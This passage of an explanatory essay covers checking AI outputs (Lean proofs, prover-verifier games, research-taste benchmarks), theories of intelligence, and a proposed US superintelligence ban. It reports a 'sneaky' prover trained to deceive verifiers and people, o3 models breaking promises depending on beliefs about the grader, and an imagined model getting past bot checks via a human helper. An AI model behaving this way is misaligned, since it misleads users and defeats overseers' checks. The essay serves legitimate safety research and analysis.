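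The procedure also can't stop an untrustworthy prover from withholding a true answer, though such a prover has almost no chance of getting a false one accepted. A wrong reply shows that the prover was guessing, mistaken or unwilling to help, but it doesn't show that the graphs are the same.

Interactive proofs work for far more than graph problems. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that they exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is whether a given player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. But the problem must be stated exactly, and an honest prover may need enormous computing power.

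### Checking a proof without understanding it

In mathematics, the verifier can be an ordinary computer program. Someone writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a talk by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, Lean rejects an incorrect proof immediately. Lean has several independent kernels, the small programs that do the checking, so people can run a proof through more than one in case a kernel has a bug.

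OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication shows how much this can achieve. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. As Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, OpenAI showed in October that the exponent can be lowered from 3 to as close to 9/4 as you like. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

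We can test a fast method by running it, but we can't establish a claim like the one in November by trying examples, because we can't run every method that anyone might invent. Reputation isn't a good guide either. According to Kasanmascheff, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had argued in September that the exponent is 2. The two results can't both be right. Someone who accepts the Lean proof can conclude that Sun's argument contains an error without finding it or deciding whether a mathematician or an AI company is more trustworthy.

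Lean can verify that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it matches what people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes "every even prime above 2". No such numbers exist, so Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of problems written in Lean, relies on careful human review to catch such mistakes. Its maintainers also plan to use AlphaProof, an AI system that proves theorems, presumably because a famous problem with a suspiciously easy proof is probably misstated.

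The matrix result shows why people have to read the formal statement. An early account, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), says that the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while Kasanmascheff says it covers division too. The difference matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, at least for number systems such as the real numbers, one can remove the divisions without changing the exponent. But the paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for $n \times n$ matrices, which is $n^{9/4}/2$, rounded up. For $n = 10{,}000$ that is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications in the textbook method. OpenAI lists this more precise bound as not formalised, so a reader who has heard that "the 9/4 proof is in Lean" could easily rely on a number that Lean has not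 checked.

A similar gap appeared in October, when OpenAI released a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version confirms a slightly slower speed than the paper states, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

Reading the formal statements is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages for an August collection of OpenAI's proofs. The release also lists the axioms each proof uses, which matters because a prover who may add any axiom can prove anything. The definitions behind the twelve statements also need checking, but many come from Lean's shared library, which hundreds of people helped write.

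Checking a proof is also different from understanding it, since Lean can check thousands of steps without indicating which ones matter. According to the November proof, a faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to check lists for repeated entries with impossibly small circuits. One step in the proof shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been looking for a result of this kind since the early 1970s, as Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Zamir thinks it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), he suggests that it could be more important than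 the matrix result.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Researchers have also tried to train language models to write ordinary answers that are easy to check, since few people who ask for help with arithmetic want to read a Lean proof. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer to school mathematics problems can make its written solutions harder to follow.

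Their remedy was to train three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier also accepts. The sneaky prover is included because a verifier trained only on accidental mistakes may not recognise deliberate ones.

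During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although training had used only a small model as the verifier. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The procedure therefore makes honest answers clearer but also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, so it helps only if users get the helpful prover. It also has no equivalent of $2^{-k}$, because the verifier learned to resist the provers it was trained against, and a much more capable prover might find a trick that none of them had tried.

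*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, avoids this weakness by using a fixed verifier with a mathematical guarantee. Goldwasser was one of the inventors of interactive proofs. Their example is a small model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Asked about 42 and 30, such a model would answer 6 and add the equation

$$(-2) \times 42 + 3 \times 30 = 6.$$

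The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer can never pass, whatever model produced it. The model may still fail to prove some of its right answers, but training makes this less common. The verifier's guarantee is better than a high average score, because a user can't know from an average whether a particular answer is wrong.

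Most proofs that people read are not in a form such a verifier can check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a language model to find faults in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, and used its verdicts to train another model to write better proofs. The verifier could also give a bad proof the right low mark but cite faults that weren't there, so they had to train against that too. With a lot of extra computing time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a contest for university students. The score is strong evidence of ability, but a verifier built from the same kind of model as the prover may miss the same errors the prover makes.

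Automatic scoring can stand in for a proof outside mathematics. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception, in small language models, and scored the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Since a method can raise a benchmark score without fixing the fault, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested the agents' methods on a benchmark they had held back, in long test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over. This is much better than relying on the agents' own claims, but it still depends on how well the benchmarks measure the faults.

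### Questions with no cheap check

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, thinks that people can hand tasks with an easily verified score even to an AI they don't trust, but that they still have to decide which scores are worth improving. Much of what we want from an intelligent adviser is on the wrong side of this line.

If a machine says that a bank has a 10% chance of failing within five years, we may have to wait five years to see whether it fails, and neither outcome will prove the forecast wrong. We could learn more from a long series of forecasts, but not whether the machine will be honest about the one bank that matters to it. Personal advice is even harder to check, because someone who chooses between two jobs never learns how the other one would have turned out.

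Long-running actions cause a different problem, because reading the log could take longer than doing the job. An agent that spends a week reorganising a company's records may take tens of thousands of steps. The company can test the finished system, but tests catch only the kinds of damage somebody thought of. It also can't repeat the job twenty times with a secret coin. It can require approval before the agent deletes anything, which at least limits the checking to steps nobody can undo.

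Only some of the work in research can be checked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments when the research problem is fixed and the result has a score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the result of the best human attempt with less than half as much computing. But somebody first had to decide that the problem was worth solving, and the score doesn't check that decision.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement of that sort. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

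For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

Even 60% is weak evidence that Fable 5 has any of this judgement. If 19 models had each guessed at random on all 92 pairs, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been about even. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, which suggests that the extra thinking helped, but with so few pairs the difference could be partly luck. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

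Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the labels on 69% of them. This implies it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on that. Partly for this reason, Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

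A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement, since the labels are opinions. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, and a reader of *TASTE* objects on the forum LessWrong that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered view. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a far larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, which reduces the role of luck. But its labels also come from reviewers, so a model with better judgement than the reviewers could lose points for disagreeing with them.

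To find out which proposals are better, someone would have to carry out the research. The 92 pairs in *TASTE* involve 50 proposals, modelled on projects from a four-month fellowship. At four months each, they would take one person nearly 17 years, and experts could still disagree about which results were worth having.

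## What a definition of intelligence leaves unexplained

Someone who checks a machine's answer can ignore how the machine works. When the answer is hard to check, we would like to understand the machine, including what it might do in the future. A definition of intelligence only settles what the word applies to, so for this we need a theory, meaning a set of testable claims about how something works and why.

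### Water before chemistry

In *Defining ‘Life’* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba asked why nobody could agree on a definition of life. They compared the problem to defining water before chemists knew about molecules.

We can define some words just by thinking about how we use them. A bachelor is an unmarried man, and no experiment could show otherwise. But early definitions of water could only list properties that people could observe, such as being wet, having no smell or taste, and quenching thirst. Another liquid might share all of these, and different people would list different ones. With molecular theory, chemists could identify water as H₂O, whether it was liquid, ice or steam, and explain why sea water differs from stream water. They could not have discovered that water is H₂O just by thinking about the word "water".

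Cleland and Chyba think we are still at an early stage in understanding life. A definition based on metabolism does not clearly exclude fire. A popular alternative defines life as a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, but this seems to exclude mules, which are sterile.

The lack of a theory caused practical trouble in 1976, when two Viking spacecraft looked for life on Mars. One experiment tested for metabolism, and the head of the biology team said its result would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life if there had been no other data. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that the first result had a chemical cause. It now seems the second instrument would have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

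Fire and the mule are counterexamples to some definitions of life, and Pittman's definition of intelligence, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, has similar ones. The thermostat that learns its owner's habits seems to meet the definition, although few people would call it intelligent. The frozen language model may fail the definition, although many people would call it intelligent.

According to a University of Colorado article, Cleland and Chyba later argued that trying to define life scientifically is a mistake. That seems too strong, because researchers need some idea of what they are looking for before they have a theory of it. The chemists who discovered the composition of water first had to decide which liquids to test. Benner (2010) argues in *Defining Life* that any definition depends on a theory that gives it meaning, and he infers which definitions scientists really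 believe from the missions they design. Viking's engineers had to rely on some view of life to choose their instruments. Wang thinks a definition is just as necessary in AI, because it gives researchers their objective.

Even a successful theory may not provide a perfect definition. An essay on the website Primordial Scoop points out that the water we drink and swim in is mostly, but not only, H₂O. Chemists can explain its properties without giving exact conditions for what counts as water. A theory of intelligence might likewise explain how people and machines solve problems but leave some borderline cases undecided.

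### How the system does it

If we define intelligence as the ability to solve problems, then saying that a machine solved a problem because it is intelligent explains little. A medical candidate in a Molière play makes the same mistake when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. Calling the machine intelligent suggests that it could solve other problems too, but doesn't explain how.

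Joseph Chen, whose standards for definitions helped show how inexact Pittman's is, thinks most definitions of intelligence have this gap. He asks how the general factor behind IQ scores would help someone survive on a desert island, and how an ability to adapt to the environment determines the next move in chess.

We often need to know how a system works to predict where it will fail. Suppose two people work out that 48 × 52 is 2,496. One uses long multiplication. The other notices that both numbers are equally far from 50 and calculates 50² − 2². Both can solve the problem, so a definition based on capability does not separate them. But the second person's trick is much harder to use on 48 × 71, while long multiplication works as before.

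Definitions that include a condition on a system's inner process explain a little more, because they exclude some mechanisms, such as looking up a stored answer. But even if we know that a system attempts, fails and revises, we don't know how it decides what to change.

### Material and body

In *What will synthetic intelligence be made of?*, Pittman (2018) suggests that the answer might be silicon, but this doesn't follow from his definition of intelligence. He means living things whose chemistry uses silicon the way ours uses carbon, not computer chips. Chemists have assembled some simple building blocks for such life, but no organisms, and Pittman admits that he hasn't "the faintest idea" what the consciousness of such a creature would be like.

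He looks for a new kind of biochemistry because he believes that life has to come before intelligence. If he is right, intelligence requires being alive in addition to learning, reasoning and solving problems, since a system could do all three without being alive. His evidence is that all known intelligence depends on carbon-based life. But that may be because evolution is the only process that has produced intelligence so far. Similarly, only living things could play a full game of chess until the twentieth century, when machines became able to as well.

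A related question is whether intelligence needs a body. Pittman (2018), in *Does Synthetic Intelligence have an Embodiment Problem?*, accepts the argument that AI can't reach human intelligence because it has no body through which to experience the world. He thinks synthetic intelligence can avoid the problem because its body needn't resemble ours. He says plants have bodies and brains "so to speak". He asks what something needs to have a body, but doesn't answer. If a plant's body is good enough, he needs to explain why a robot's isn't, or even that of a computer with a camera and a microphone.

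Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence doesn't need a body at all. By embodiment they mean being present in physical space. Grounding is what gives symbols meaning, by connecting them consistently with things outside the symbols. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and consider what each requires:

- Motivation requires an agent to prefer some states to others, and it can't get these preferences from symbols alone.
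- Prediction requires neither a body nor grounding, because language models can predict text from statistical patterns.
- Understanding cause and effect requires an agent to act and observe the results, but this can happen in any environment with consistent rules, including a digital one.
- Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and to get more of the good ones, as programs have done in chess and Go.

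They illustrate the conclusion with an imaginary language model that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It works on the internet, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, sells software, and drops whatever earns too little. A person transfers money and gets the model past checks designed to block bots, but only follows the model's instructions.

The example is plausible, though the helper in effect serves as the model's body. Ma and Narayanan could reply that a paralysed person may also depend on helpers and is no less intelligent for it. Their conclusion also depends on which properties they chose, which is a more serious limitation. They accept that an agent may need a body to have physical intuition, such as a sense of how a stack of plates will fall, but deny that intelligence requires this intuition. Someone who thinks it does can accept the rest of their argument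 and still conclude that intelligence requires a body. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

The word "embodiment" also has more than one meaning. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* uses it to mean an organism's dependence on its surroundings, which makes those surroundings matter to the organism. A mouse, for example, will die without food. In this sense, giving the money-making model a robot arm would not make it embodied, because nothing bad would happen to it if it earned nothing. The paper expresses doubt that engineers could re-create this dependence in a machine, or that they could control the machine if they did.

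### Whether it feels anything

In his essay on embodiment, Pittman complains that an AI program can play chess but can't describe what it is like to play. His complaint is about consciousness, not learning, reasoning or solving problems. The neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

Seth gives intelligence and consciousness separate working definitions. For intelligence, which is about what a system can do, he borrows Legg and Hutter's idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments. For consciousness, he uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. It probably feels like something to be a bat but not to be a stone. An ant that learns its way home through a desert arguably behaves intelligently, whether or not it feels anything.

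Intelligence and consciousness may still be connected in practice. Seth suggests that you can't feel regret, as opposed to disappointment, unless you can compare plans and think about their consequences. But he thinks people too readily assume that intelligence and consciousness go together, because we have both and consider ourselves special. Saying that language models "hallucinate" suggests that they have experiences, so he prefers "confabulate", which means making things up without realising it.

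Seth doubts that ordinary computers can be conscious. He defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Some of what a brain does may depend on what it is made of or on continuous processes, such as chemicals spreading between cells, which a digital computer can only approximate. He doesn't think life has to be carbon-based, so on his view Pittman's silicon organism might be conscious, but a program on a silicon chip probably wouldn't be.

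Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and what its parts do, not on what the parts are made of. They can accept that a simulated stomach digests no food and reply that consciousness may be more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. The philosopher David Chalmers supported functionalism with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness needs living cells, it must either vanish suddenly when one particular cell is replaced, or fade while the person still sincerely describes vivid colours. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible.

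This is a strong argument if such chips are possible. Seth's supporters can answer that a chip that did everything a nerve cell does, including its chemistry, might have to be very like a living cell. Neither side has shown what consciousness depends on. A functionalist can accept both of Seth's working definitions and still reject his biological view, so the definitions don't settle whether a machine is conscious. In a passage that Seth quotes, Turing accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness but didn't think we had to solve it before asking whether machines can think.

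### What it will want and do next

Pittman's conditions require a system to be able to solve problems, but they don't specify which problems it will try to solve. Ma and Narayanan include motivation in their definition, but almost any goal satisfies it. They say an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. We should expect this if almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

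A system's past behaviour may not reveal its goals either. Suppose two AI travel agents have each booked a thousand trips without a complaint. One has learned to get customers to their destinations, and the other has learned to get bookings confirmed. When an airline cancels a flight, the first agent finds another route, while the second does nothing because it already has its confirmation. Both can learn, reason and solve problems, and their records were equally good until the cancellation.

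With a theory of how training produces goals, we might have predicted the difference from how each agent was trained, just as a chemist can predict the freezing point of water from how much salt it contains. The experiment with OpenAI's o3, in which models kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed about the grader, is an early step towards such a theory because it identified something in training that affects what models do. A definition of intelligence could have helped the researchers choose which models to study, but it could not have helped them predict the result.

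### One kind of thing or several

A single theory of intelligence may be impossible, because intelligence may not be a natural kind, a category set by nature rather than by human convention. Water is a natural kind, but jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people had grouped under one name. Cleland and Chyba accept that life may not be a natural kind either, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. Intelligence could have one underlying nature in people, crows and machines, or it could be several different things that share a name.

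The general factor in people's test scores suggests that human abilities have something in common. But the same abilities don't have to occur together in a machine, which can reason well and still be unable to remember what happened the day before.

Chen wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing when we compare two AI systems as when we compare two people. He proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Suppose you allow 30 minutes for the walk to school, but after 20 minutes you are only halfway. You predict that you will be late, so you start to run. The ability to predict explains how you know that you will be late, but not why you run. If prediction were enough, a weather-forecasting system would also count as intelligent, so Chen adds the ability to benefit.

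Chen also divides prediction into two types. Reactive prediction is a quick response to something happening now, as when you jump out of the way of a car. Spontaneous prediction takes longer and needs no outside trigger, as when you plan next year's holiday. He thinks plants and fungi probably lack spontaneous prediction, and that current AI may lack it too. Language models are hard to place in this scheme. They can spend hours planning and testing ideas, which looks spontaneous, but like many employees, they usually do this only after somebody has given them a task.

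Chen's proposal goes further than Pittman's towards explaining intelligent behaviour because it includes a mechanism, in which the system predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses one that leads to a better state. It also fits some evidence, such as a correlation between people's predictive ability and their IQ scores. But it is unclear whether the proposal is a theory or a definition. If it is a theory, an animal that solved unfamiliar problems without predicting anything would refute it. If it is a definition, that animal would not count as intelligent, and no discovery could prove Chen wrong. He calls the proposal a hypothesis, which suggests a theory. According to Cleland and Chyba, "water is H₂O" also began as a testable conjecture and came to work like a definition only after molecular theory had succeeded.

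The word "benefit" causes a further problem, because we have to know what counts as a benefit to a system before we can say how intelligent it is. Chen imagines two people who both predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. He thinks a definition based on prediction alone is wrong to count them as equally intelligent. But if the other person enjoys walking in the rain, leaving the umbrella at home is just as sensible. For a language model, we would have to decide whether to count what helps the user, what helps the company, or what earned a high score in training.

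Wang's survey supports having several concepts of intelligence. He finds existing definitions incompatible, but thinks each has its own theoretical and practical value. Chen objects that people will misunderstand each other if one word stands for different concepts. This is true, but it is equally a reason to use a different word for each concept, as Carnap did when he separated two meanings of "probability". We could then describe the breadth of GPT-5 and the puzzle skill of Cognizant's small model separately, without deciding which is more intelligent.

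Using separate names for different abilities means giving up a single ranking of people and machines, which is what Chen most wants. Separate names still seem safer until somebody has a good theory, because a single name makes it easy to overlook a difference, and scientists can merge the names later if two abilities turn out to have the same basis.

### A ban that needs a definition

Lawmakers can use a definition that explains nothing, just as a speed limit can regulate drivers without explaining why cars crash. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, requires a definition of this practical kind. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced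 AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass Congress.

Sanders and Casar's definition of artificial superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it compares with people in other ways.

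If Chen, Belkin and colleagues are right that current language models match people across a broad range of tasks, the first wording would already have covered those models. The new wording wouldn't cover them on that ground alone, because it requires a system to exceed people. It still doesn't settle which domains count, or whether a system has to exceed an average person or an expert.

A day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, President Trump told the United Nations that US government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The new wording wouldn't change which systems the bill bans, since the bill contains its own definition of the term. It would only make the law harder to follow for anyone who assumed the term meant the same thing in every document.

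The bill's sponsors want to prevent people from building machines that humans can't control, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Exceeding human ability is only a rough sign that a machine can't be controlled. A system might be better than us at most things and still obey every order, while a much narrower one might be excellent at breaking into computers and impossible to stop.

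The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which are easier to connect with control. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. On a broad reading, the ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover any model that has passed the Turing test.

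In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the bill would ban systems that already exist. One trait the bill lists is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. They also say that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. People could argue about how much acceleration counts as "greatly", but Schlangen points out that "greatly" doesn't apply to "automate".

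The sponsors might be happy to ban today's most advanced models. Casar has said only that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But if the ban already covers those models, it is unclear what the temporary pause would add for them. The uncertainty also matters more than it would in a philosophical dispute because, according to Schlangen, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers would need to know in advance whether the ban covered their models.

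Inspectors don't need a theory of intelligence to test whether a model can hack into a computer. But the bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is a claim about cause and effect. To judge whether the six traits are the right ones, Congress would need to know how a system that can deceive people or modify itself might become superintelligent, and a definition can't explain that.
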